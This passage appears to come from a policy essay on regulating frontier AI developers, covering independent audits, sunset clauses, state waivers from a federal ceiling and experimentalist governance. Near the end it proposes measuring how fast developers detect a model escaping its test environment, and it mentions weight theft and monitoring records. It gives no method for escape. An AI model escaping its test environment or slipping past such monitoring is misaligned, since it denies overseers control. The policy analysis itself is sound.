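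Different methods produce learning only when someone compares them on the same company. The bill makes this possible by letting the regulator order an extra assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. Suppose one organization finds four flaws in Larkfield's safeguards and a second, working separately, finds six, three of which are the same. Together they have found 4 + 6 − 3 = 7 flaws. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from two such samples by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap. Here that gives 4 × 6 / 3 = 8, so about one flaw probably remains to be found. If the overlap had been only one, the estimate would have been 24, with 15 still to find.

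The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that every flaw is equally easy to find. If both organizations worked from documents that Larkfield selected, they would tend to find the same flaws and the estimate would be too low.

Verifiers may also disagree because their values differ. The July bill's standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two verifiers could run identical tests and reach opposite verdicts if one expected the model to speed up medical research and the other didn't. Officials would learn more by comparing test results than by comparing verdicts.

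### Laws that expire

No legislature had to reconsider its stand-your-ground law when the homicide studies appeared. A sunset clause, which ends a law on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, would have forced a decision. The June draft of the Great American AI Act had two sunset clauses, which would have ended its ban on state laws and its section on verification organizations after three years.

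Three years is a short trial for the audits. The first would have been due within a year of enactment and the rest every six months after that, so Congress would have seen perhaps four rounds before it had to vote. Those rounds could show whether auditors found broken promises, but they would be little help in judging whether companies had become safer.

Sunsets also end useful laws, a drawback their supporters tend to overlook. Suppose an audit duty has a 70 percent chance of being worth keeping. Congress has an even chance of voting on it in time, and decides correctly if it does. With a sunset, the chance of losing a useful duty is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent. Without one, the chance of keeping a useless duty is 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 percent. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, a sunset makes sense only for a rule that is more likely than not to be bad.

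This is a reason to put an end date on the ceiling but not on the audits. A ceiling stops states from producing the evidence that could show it was a mistake, so waiting for that evidence before repealing it would not work. For audits, a required evaluation in the third year would give Congress most of the benefit of a sunset without the risk that a useful duty expires because the Senate ran out of time.

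### Permission to depart

In 2014 Romano proposed that a country wanting to depart from the Basel bank rules should submit its plan to other regulators for review. Those regulators would monitor any departure they approved and could withdraw permission if it threatened the wider financial system. Most countries would keep the common rule, but regulators would usually have an alternative to study.

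The closest American example is the regulation of car emissions. The federal Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting their own emission standards for new vehicles, but California can ask for a waiver to set stricter ones, and other states may then adopt California's rules in place of the federal ones. Manufacturers therefore face at most two sets of standards, and regulators have had a second set to learn from for more than fifty years. But the arrangement depends on the federal government's willingness to allow it. In 2025 Congress passed resolutions canceling waivers for three sets of California's rules, and California sued.

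A similar clause could let states seek exceptions to a federal ceiling on frontier AI laws. Massachusetts, for example, might ask to require outside evaluations for five years, on the condition that it publish the results. The reviewing agency would need to decide quickly and presume that a stricter rule was acceptable, because an agency free to refuse every request could keep the ceiling fully in place.

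Permission to try lighter rules would have to go to Larkfield rather than to a state, because the company sells the same model everywhere. For example, Larkfield might ask to give officials direct access to its monitoring records instead of quarterly summaries of internal risk. If officials spotted more problems in the year of direct access than they had from the summaries, they might offer the option to other companies. This resembles Frazier's regulatory sandbox, but adds a power for reviewers to end the trial if it became dangerous.

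### Shared goals, local methods

Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin's 2008 article on the European Union, *Learning from Difference*, describes a more ambitious system, which they call experimentalist governance. Central and local bodies first agree on broad goals and on how to measure progress. Local bodies then pursue the goals as they think best. In return, they report regularly and take part in reviews where others who have used different methods question their results. Finally, the participants revise the goals, measures and procedures based on what they have learned.

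Europe's water law of 2000 set a goal of "good status" for rivers, lakes and coastal waters, and let countries choose their own measures for each river basin, in plans they revise every six years. Because scientists in different countries measured river health differently, the countries ran a joint exercise to make sure that "good" meant about the same thing in Finland as in Spain. This system made failure easy to see but didn't give anyone enough reason to correct it. The original deadline was 2015, but the European Environment Agency reported in 2024 that only 37 percent of surface waters had good or high ecological status.

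The frontier template already leaves methods to the companies, but no law sets a common measure of success or makes companies explain their results to one another. A state could start with a goal that can be tested against near misses, such as detecting any model that leaves its test environment. If four developers took an average of nine days to detect an escape and two took four hours, the slower four would have to explain the difference or adopt something like the faster companies' method.

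This comes closest to meeting all four conditions, but companies would have to reveal weaknesses to their competitors, and SB 53 does not let Cal OES pass incident reports to other developers. Companies might also concentrate on whatever the state measured, for example by detecting escapes quickly while neglecting the theft of model weights.

Sabel and Zeitlin propose dealing with reluctant participants through a "penalty default", a rule unattractive enough that cooperating looks better. The standards that Newsom's advisers proposed in November could serve as one. Developers would have to follow the state's methods instead of their own unless they shared their results and accepted questions from their peers. But the default would also have to be safe enough to use, and officials would have to write it before they knew which methods worked.
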